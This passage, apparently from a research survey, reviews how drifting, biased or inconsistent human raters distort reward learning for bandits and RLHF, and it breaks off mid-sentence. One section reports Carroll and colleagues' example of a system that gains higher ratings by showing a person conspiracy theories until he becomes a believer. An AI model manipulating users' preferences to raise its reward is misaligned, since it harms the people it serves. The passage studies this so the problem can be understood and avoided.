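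This cannot happen if the arms can be ranked in every round and their winning margins meet two conditions. When arm A ranks above B and B ranks above C, A's margin over C must be at least as large as its margin over B, and no larger than A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. The Bradley-Terry model meets both conditions. Under them, Suk and Agarwal give an algorithm whose regret grows with the number of significant changes rather than all changes, and which doesn't need to know that number in advance.

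Windows and discounting reduce the influence of old ratings at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has changed. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) also studies methods that restart when they detect a change. One of its algorithms regularly compares every pair of arms and restarts when an arm's win rate differs too much between the two halves of a recent window. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this algorithm would restart if raters developed a liking for one arm, but not if they became stricter about everything.

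### Discounting old preference labels

Preference data for language models can also go out of date. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It normally gives old and new labels equal weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each label's term in the training loss by a factor γ for every time step of the label's age. With γ = 0.95, a label from 14 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one, and a label from 50 steps ago about 8% as much.

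The bound applies to the expected reward that the final model loses at the present time, rather than to regret over all rounds. For a simplified model with d features, n labels and a drift budget B, this loss is of order d·√B·n^(−1/4). Halving the loss takes about 16 times as many labels if B stays the same, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

In experiments with Llama 2 7B, Son and colleagues simulated opinions that moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt helped little. In another test, they simulated drift by labelling the earlier data with one reward model and the later data with another. Their method beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points when the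 switch came late and reversed most labels. Without drift, the two methods did equally well.

The test with two reward models amounts to a change of rater. The second reward model also supplied the test labels, so the scores measured agreement with that model. If the first reward model had been more accurate, the same scores would have meant that the language model had learned worse preferences.

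*Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model does not correct an outdated reward either. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) proves a regret bound for recommendation when users' tastes change, but it again measures regret against the rewards at each moment.

### Did the reward change, or the rater?

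Suppose two arms have true means of 0.6 and 0.5, and raters are honest for the first 500,000 rounds. The second arm's mean rating then rises to 0.7 for another 500,000 rounds. Either the arm has improved, or the raters have started to overrate it by 0.2. The table shows the regret in the second half, excluding regret incurred while learning.

| | The second arm improved | The raters changed |
|---|---|---|
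| True means in the second half | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| Mean ratings in the second half | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Regret if the learner follows recent ratings | 0 | 50,000 |
| Regret if it stays with the first arm | 50,000 | 0 |

The ratings are the same in both cases, so by the two-world argument any learner has a regret of at least 25,000 in one of them. Adding a window, a discount or a change detector only makes the learner switch sooner. The guarantees for these methods still hold, but only for regret measured in ratings.

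The underlying problem is that

change in mean rating = change in true reward + change in shift

and the ratings show only the sum. To separate the two parts, the learner needs something whose true reward can't have changed.

### Repeated reference items

One solution is to have the raters judge the same reference item at intervals. Suppose the item's mean rating was 0.5 at first. If that mean has also risen to 0.7, the raters have become more generous by 0.2, and the second arm has not improved. If it is still 0.5, the second arm's improvement is real. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 200 ratings of the reference item before the change and 200 after give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of 0.05.

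Continuous drift is harder to measure because old ratings of the reference go out of date. If the shift moves by 0.001 with each new reference rating, the best simple average uses about the last 80 ratings and has a typical error of about 0.07. This error is too large to compare arms with a gap of 0.05.

The method assumes that the reference's quality is fixed, which may not be true of an answer about current events. It also assumes that drift affects the reference and the arms equally. If raters have come to like a friendly tone, they may still rate a plain reference answer as before, and the learner would treat their new taste as an improvement in the friendly arm. A varied set of references reduces this risk. Raters must also not recognise the references, or they may repeat their earlier ratings. If the references' true quality is unknown, they can show only how ratings have changed, so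 any bias present from the start remains.

### Experts whose accuracy drifts

If the correct answers become known later, every case can serve as a reference item. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses this in a system that decides for each case whether to rely on a classifier or defer to a human expert. Most such systems assume that the expert's accuracy is constant. This system accounts for the expert's position in the session and, in one version, whether the expert's recent answers were correct.

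The CIFAR-10H dataset contains realistic examples of drift. Its 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second hundred images. A worker with a constant accuracy of 95% would show such a fall by chance less than once in a thousand sessions. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images were not the cause. Nine of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so those checks can miss substantial drift.

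Large drift was nevertheless rare, at 0.7% of workers in one short and easy task. Mou and colleagues selected three of the 18 for their experiments because their accuracy changed in clear patterns:

| Worker | Attention checks passed | Accuracy during the session | System accuracy, ignoring drift | System accuracy, using recent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 6 of 10 | nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a steep fall | 90.4% | 93.7% |
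| 1004 | 9 of 10 | a brief drop to about 15%, then full recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 8 of 10 | nearly perfect for most of the session, then a decline and partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.8% |

These results come from simulated experts with the three workers' accuracy curves. When Mou and colleagues replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the gain came from knowing the pattern of drift in advance. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, because the expert followed the same curve in training and testing. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that curve.

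A system that rarely defers to an expert also can't detect that the expert has recovered, because it sees only the answers it requests. A neglected arm poses the same monitoring problem, and Mou and colleagues suggest the same remedy, which is to defer occasionally just to gather feedback.

Their method assumes that the task doesn't change, so the correct label for a cat is still "cat" as the worker tires. Any change in how often the worker's labels match the correct ones must then come from the worker.

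### When the preferences themselves change

No such outside standard exists when the true reward is what a person wants. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics to keep participants from recognising the repeats. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often on difficult choices.

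Here the reference items were fixed, but a new answer could mean that the person had made an error or had changed their mind. Many participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. If they were tired, a system should learn from their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that people would also have to explain their reasons. They consider Son and colleagues' discounting suitable for genuine changes of mind, but not for fatigue or noise. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly criticises RLHF for treating one-off judgements as stable, and argues for asking people again after they have seen how an answer worked out.

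The learner may also cause the drift. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function depends on a mental state that the AI's actions can alter. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who rates it +100. If the system does this for ten steps, the ratings he gives at each step total 800, but the total by his original preferences is −1,000.

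A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Discounting old ratings can't prevent this, because his new ratings are sincere. If the system stuck to his initial preferences, it would not convert him, but if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one. Periodically refitting the reward model may not help either, since Bob would ask for more of the same.

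Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| those held at each moment | rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| those held at the end | ignores every earlier objection |
| those held at the start | can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| those the person would have had without the AI | rules out helping them to improve on these, and can still reward influence |
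| those held at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | often allows only inaction |
| those of the moment, with no planning ahead | can still reward clickbait |
| one set chosen as correct | someone has to choose it |
| all of them, with each preferring the AI's behaviour to inaction or being indifferent | may allow only inaction |

The first is closest to the regret used for changing rewards, which compares the learner with the best arm at each moment. Bob's problem does not arise in the usual bandit models, where rewards change independently of what the learner does. Son and colleagues target present preferences, but acknowledge that future users will receive a model fitted to past preferences.

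Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition is right in every case. They point out that the mathematics of Bob's example could equally describe an influence most people would welcome. So even if we knew exactly how a person's preferences respond to the system, we might not know which of those preferences should count as the true reward.

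## Reward inference with a wrong model of the rater

A learner sees only a person's choices, and to infer a reward from them it needs a model of how people choose. If the model is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward, even if the person's preferences never change and their choices are recorded perfectly.

### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality. A person chooses option a with a probability proportional to

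e^(β·r(a))

where r(a) is the option's reward and β is the person's reliability. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, a person picks the better option 73% of the time at β = 10 and over 99% of the time at β = 50. For two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, so standard RLHF makes the same assumption. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses one formula of this kind for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

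If a person picks the first of two options with probability p, a learner can invert the formula to infer that the difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p))/β. For p = 73%, a learner that assumes β = 10 infers a difference of 0.1, and one that assumes β = 5 infers 0.2. Both learners rank the options correctly. But a Boltzmann-rational person never picks the worse option more often than the better one, so the model accounts for random errors and not for systematic bias.

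### Separating goals from reasoning errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They ask whether a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation could work out both the reward function and the planner.

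A learner can't infer what a person wants from behaviour alone, because many pairs of a reward and a way of acting on it fit the same behaviour. Suppose someone always takes the stairs instead of the lift. They may like stairs and be good at getting what they want. They may hate stairs and reliably do the opposite of what they want. Or they may not care, and take the stairs whatever their goals are. Each explanation can be extended to cover everything the person does, so further observation can't rule any of them out. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner in this position risks at least half of the maximum regret.

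The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that this doesn't help:

1. Running any planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour. A program for a pair that fits is therefore, with a few extra lines, a program for the behaviour.
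2. A few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the three explanations above.
3. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits, and may be shorter than the true one.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines of code, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The same ambiguity arose with evaluators, who may be mostly right if one ranking is true or mostly wrong if the reverse is true.

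The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that can express these basic steps briefly, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the three above, because it has to specify the size of every bias, including how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Even without that conjecture, the reversed explanation shows that simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite.

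People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational, which they call normative assumptions. Their result doesn't establish how much a learner could infer with a modest assumption of this kind, such as that people choose what they want more often than not. Most later work assumes a model of the person and examines how wrong that model can be.

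### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how a learner with unlimited data is affected by errors in its model of the rater. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality but has the wrong β, it still ranks all policies correctly. No other error in the model comes with that guarantee. To find only the best policy, it is enough that the rater chooses every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. In a bandit problem, this means the rater's errors must leave the best arm ranked first. A learner that assumes perfect choices has no guarantee under any error in its model.

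When actions have later consequences, the learner must also assume how much the person discounts future rewards and what they expect their actions to cause. If either assumption is wrong, none of the standard models guarantees that the learner will infer the right reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the resulting error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor can cause an error of at least 0.5.

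A reward function can contain a bonus for entering a state and an equal penalty for leaving it. At one discount factor the two cancel, so they don't affect the person's behaviour, and the learner may infer a reward that includes them. If the discount factor is off by 0.001, a bonus of 1,000 leaves one point per step uncancelled. Designers could exclude such rewards in advance, but they would have to be sure they weren't excluding the true one.

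Skalse and Abate find the same sensitivity to tiny changes in the observed behaviour, but their error scale can overstate the problem here. Suppose two arms have rewards of 0.501 and 0.499, so a person with β = 1 picks the better one 50.05% of the time. If the observed figure is 49.95%, the inferred order reverses and the error reaches its maximum of 1, although choosing the wrong arm loses only 0.002 per round.

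### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the assumed probability of what the person chose.

The discouraging theorem applies when the range of actions is continuous. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value. In the paper's bandit example, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a parameter θ sets whether low or high numbers are better. The true θ is near 0, so low numbers are better, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval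 next to 1. If the learner's only data is one choice from that interval, it infers that θ is near 1.

Hong and colleagues describe this construction as adversarial and unlikely in practice. In their example, the bias makes each option in the interval a billion times more likely. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks from it only about once in 1,700 choices, so a larger sample would usually correct the error.

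The encouraging theorem assumes strong log-concavity. As the reward parameter rises, the log-probability of each choice must follow a curve that bends downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. An option that has started to become less popular therefore can't become more popular again. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (error in the model)

With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood is lower at the true reward than at the best-fitting reward by at most the error in the model. Because its curvature is at least c, the average log-likelihood falls by at least cx²/2 at distance x from the best-fitting reward. So if the true reward is at distance x, cx²/2 can't exceed the error in the model.

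In the earlier example with arms of 0.6 and 0.5, the theorem's bound holds, but the learner still prefers the wrong arm. Overrating the second arm by 0.2 lowered the first arm's share of wins from 52.5% to 47.5%, a model error of only 0.005. With c at about 0.25, the theorem limits the squared error in the difference between the arms to 0.04, and so the error to 0.2. The learner infers a difference of −0.1 instead of 0.1, which is an error of exactly 0.2.

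Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best, which rules out the hidden bonuses in Skalse and Abate's proof. This is why they can prove a linear bound for a wrong discount factor, where Skalse and Abate find no tolerance. But the bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it guarantees only that the error in the model is at most about 167.

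In their experiments, more accurate models of people consistently led to more accurate inferred rewards. Some experiments used small grid worlds with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over random events. Others used the game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position. Ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, the error in the inferred position fell. However, the learner had to infer only one number, and the improved models approached the exact policy that had produced the data. Researchers modelling real people don't know that policy.

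Hong and colleagues also simulated players who were still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from such a player in a bandit problem. If the player's regret is sublinear, an observer who always copies the player's last choice has almost the same regret, and so finds the best arm. But the observer can't recover the rewards of the other arms, because the player may rarely play them. If the player's choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known β, the observer can recover all the rewards, up to a common constant, from how often the player chooses each arm.

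### The short-sighted person

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that a known bias can make behaviour more informative. In one of their grid worlds, a far reward worth 4 lies beyond a hole, and a near reward is worth either 1 or 0. A far-sighted person walks around the hole to the far reward in both cases, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the near reward's value. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the near reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A learner that knows how far ahead this person plans can infer the near reward's value from their behaviour.

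A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality draws the wrong conclusion from the same behaviour. Suppose the short-sighted person goes to the near reward nine times out of ten. Ignoring discounting and the danger of the hole, a learner with β = 1 infers that the near reward is worth 2.2 more than the far one, when it is worth 3 less. Changing β changes the size of the inferred difference but not its sign. An agent trained on the inferred reward goes to the near reward and gets 3 less each time than it would from the far one.

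Chan and colleagues repeated the test in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The last column of the table converts their results into the typical probability that a learner with the correct model gave to the true reward function, starting from 25%.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
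| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward was. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if their reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged otherwise.

In 20 randomly generated problems, every simulated bias except loss aversion, seven of the eight, was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. Even Boltzmann noise can help, because a perfectly rational person always picks a reward of 0.6 or 0.9 over one of 0.5, while a Boltzmann-rational person picks the 0.9 more often than the 0.6.

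All these gains require the right model. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had some other bias, the wrong assumption did far more harm than the bias, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. Learners that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often beat those that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did learners that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting.

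### What raters expect the agent to do

Raters may also disagree with the learner about what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who compares a short drive along a cliff with a longer drive inland. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. If the trained car is less skilled, it may drive off the edge.

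In a simplified version, the safe option is worth 0, and the risky one leads to +10 if the agent then acts correctly and −10 if it doesn't. A rater who assumes a perfect agent picks the risky option, but if the agent acts correctly only 30% of the time, that option is worth −4 on average. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal one by at most δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and an agent that follows all of them.

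One test of this used a simulated agent that sometimes moved at random. The correct belief about how often it did so gave the highest return in three of four settings. When half of the moves were random, the return was −7.4 with the correct belief and −8.5 if the rater assumed the agent was perfect. In the fourth setting, where a tenth of the moves were random, the return was 1.5 with the correct belief and 3.1 with the assumption of a perfect agent.

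In a study with 259 recruits, participants first watched a self-driving car obey the rules, watched it crash, or saw no video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. After attention checks and balancing the groups, 138 participants remained, and the analysis used only answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video. The result suggests that raters' judgements of identical clips can depend on what they have seen the agent do elsewhere.

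### Giving less weight to suspect judgements

A single β treats all judgements as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each one. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the judgement, and then

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. D depends on the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common mistake keeps full weight.

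Their larger test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 biases, each with an unbiased and a biased answer. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to fine-tune the language model Mistral 7B. Before this training, Mistral gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β = 1 reduced this to 1.8%, and other fixed values of β did no better. With adjusted β values, the share of unbiased answers rose to 67.6%, and it was still 53.5% when there were five biased labels for every unbiased one.

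The fixed values failed because changing β for all judgements rescales the inferred rewards without changing their order, as in Skalse and Abate's theorem. With three biased labels for every unbiased one, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward only if its labels have more than three times the β of the biased ones. The method therefore depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one percentage point.

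Horter and colleagues also used trusted information. They corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias and chose θ and k by how well the reward model separated unbiased from biased answers. Such information is available for errors in probability or logic, where psychologists agree on the right answer. It is harder to get for preferences such as liking a friendly tone, which might be a bias or part of what the person wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's stated preferences, and say they apply the method only to well-documented biases.

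### What simulated biases leave out

Most of these experiments simulate one bias at a time, with a fixed strength and a known formula. Chan and colleagues point out that real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has discovered. The learners in their experiments also choose from a list of rewards that always includes the true one, which a designer can't guarantee. Horter and colleagues' simulated raters make only errors that have already been identified, so the results don't show how the method handles unfamiliar ones.

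An advantage of simulations is that researchers know the true reward. In Lunar Lander, they could set it by telling people where to land, but no one can assign a person's preferences between two chatbot answers. Chan and colleagues considered asking people to state their reward functions and comparing these with the inferred ones, but rejected the idea because biases could distort the statements too.

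## Experiments and audits of human raters

The true reward of a chatbot's answer or a website comment is unknown, so researchers usually can't measure a real rater's shift directly. But they can detect changes in it, for example by having people rate the same item under different conditions.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action on its own merits. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, ranging from punishments such as an electric shock to rewards such as treats.

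The dog's behaviour did not depend on this feedback. In the first two of three rounds, one group saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the forbidden area, a second saw an "alright" dog that took a long detour around it, and a third saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the last round, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback on the first step of that detour.

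| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers tended to reward this step if the dog had been bad before, and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. Tiredness could explain why earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but it doesn't easily explain why the same step earned a reward in one group and a punishment in another. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one step of a simple game, and the paper's account of the experiment doesn't state the number of participants.

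MacGlashan and colleagues model this feedback as an action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the learner's current choices. In a bandit problem, this subtracts the same amount from every arm at any given time, but the amount grows as the learner improves. Suppose two arms have true means of 0.6 and 0.5. While the learner mostly plays the second arm, the first gets ratings of about 0.1 and the second about 0. Once it mostly plays the first arm, the ratings drop to about 0 and −0.1. The second arm is therefore rated mostly early and the first mostly late, so both average ratings are close to 0 and the better arm's lead almost disappears.

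A learner can avoid this by using each rating to adjust its current behaviour instead of averaging ratings over time. MacGlashan and colleagues built such a learner, COACH, and used it to teach a robot five behaviours. However, the advantage model only partly fits their data. It predicts neutral feedback for an "alright" dog that repeats its earlier behaviour, but trainers punished that dog.

People may also intend rewards as information. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an owner who hands a dog a biscuit for each step towards the house. A dog that takes a biscuit to mean "correct" will go inside, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible will keep walking back and forth on the path.

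In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 single steps, each by a different dog, on a three-by-three grid. Of these people, 36 gave feedback that would have given a dog a net reward for walking in a loop. One six-step loop had an average total reward of 1.20, where the largest reward for a single step was 1. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could use only physical rewards and punishments and half only verbal ones. Such loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

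In two further experiments, each trainer worked with a single dog that gradually mastered the task. After two days of perfect performance, the six-step loop still earned 0.67. In the longer version, with 41 trainers and seven perfect days, it earned 0.19, not significantly different from zero. Trainers still rewarded the correct steps along the way, but less than at the start. They may have been responding to the dog's progress or getting bored, and it is unclear which because there was no comparison group whose dog failed to improve.

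Ho and colleagues point out that the two ways of using rewards look the same if the task is a single choice among actions. The loops they describe, in which a learner earns extra reward by undoing its last action and repeating it, are therefore a problem for agents that act over many steps but can't occur in a bandit problem.

### Planted votes

Models of herding assume that people follow earlier ratings. Ordinary website data can't easily confirm this, because a comment with many early votes may just be good. To avoid this problem, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments on a news discussion site an up vote, a down vote or no vote over five months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 95,290 of the comments received no planted vote, so 5,991 did. Random assignment made the groups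 about equal in quality on average, so any systematic difference in later votes came from the planted ones.

The first person to see a comment with a planted up vote was 32% more likely to vote it up (a relative increase, for example from 10% to 13.2%). The effect accumulated, and final scores were 25% higher on average. Planted down votes had no such lasting effect. A few readers voted the comment down too, but more responded by voting it up.

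The herding models described earlier don't predict this asymmetry, because they assume a negative rating lowers later ratings as much as a positive one raises them. They also assume that every user gives a rating. In the experiment, planted votes of both kinds made people more likely to vote, and since users of this site mostly vote up, higher turnout raised scores even if nobody changed their opinion. The size of the effect also varied by topic and by whether the reader saw the opinions of friends or enemies, so one shouldn't expect the same percentages on other sites.

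In the herding models, a learner's ability to recover a comment's true quality depends on whether the weight people give their own judgement falls towards zero as votes accumulate. The reported effects can't be used to determine this, because they come from planting a single vote at the start. They show that early ratings matter, but they don't measure how much weight a reader gives to a thousand earlier votes.

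### Rising scores in online marketplaces

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online labour market where employers rate the remote workers they hire. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home sharing and one for renting out a durable good.

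The workers might have become better, or the employers more lenient. To separate these explanations, Filippas and colleagues used two additional measures of satisfaction that are less prone to inflation.

The platform collected private feedback for ten months without showing it to workers or other employers. Over nine months, average private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. Employers were also more candid in private. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more, whereas hardly any employers combined favorable private feedback with a low public rating.

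The other measure was the written comment left with each rating. The researchers trained a model on early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later comments. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars over the whole period, but the predicted rating reached only 4.25. Inflation therefore accounts for 0.61 of the 0.90 stars, or about 68% of the rise. A simpler check without the model also points to inflation, since employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

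The 68% estimate would be too low if written praise also became inflated, and there are signs that it did. It would be too high if equally satisfied employers began writing blander comments. The researchers found no evidence of selection effects that would bias the estimate, but it depends on the method. In a 2017 draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, they attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards.

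A policy change suggests why employers were lenient. In March 2015 the platform began to publish workers' average private scores. It updated them only after every five new ratings, so that workers could not tell who had given which rating. Private scores began rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. Since workers could hardly retaliate against an anonymous rating, Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers had been lenient because they did not want to hurt workers' prospects. The policy applied to everyone at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it suggests that people rate differently when they know a rating has consequences.

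Inflation of this size would exceed any useful corruption budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.61 stars is about 0.15 per rating, or 15,000 over 100,000 ratings. Inflation also pushed ratings toward the top of the scale, which shrinks the differences between workers' ratings. In the last two and a half years of the data, 83% of ratings were above 4.75.

### Raters who contradict themselves

The people who supply training data for language models also give ratings that are hard to reconcile. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides these raters' answers into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from misreading or misunderstanding the task. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may still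 be unsettled.

Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, for people who had scored an identical answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and sorted them by hand.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | the same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
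| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | a reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The contradictions are real, but the labels are interpretations. One criterion for a non-attitude was that the researchers could not imagine a stable preference about the content, so all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk predictably ended up in that category. A rater could also give the same greeting very different scores by judging each reply relative to others they had just seen, as the dog trainers seem to have done. Because the sample contains only contradictions, it can't show how common they are. For the broader group of near-identical prompts, the paper reports inconsistency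 in 20% of pairs in one table and 55% in another, at the same similarity threshold.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, helps distinguish noise from shift. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equally harmful.

| Subject of both requests | Mean harm, first version | Mean harm, second version | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
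|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of raters contradicted themselves on the app, but their errors went in both directions and the average hardly moved, as one would expect from noise. About as many contradicted themselves on the reactor, but there the average fell by 15 points. If the two reactor requests are equally dangerous, the wording caused that drop. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show which pattern is more typical.

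### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five drawn from all raters, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine both sets of changes, since 28 is roughly that share of about 150 prompts. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Some of these changes may also be due to chance, since a panel of five could easily reach either verdict on a borderline prompt.

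It is tempting to see the changed verdicts as corrected errors, but the filter doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. It sorts prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculates, for each rater and theme,

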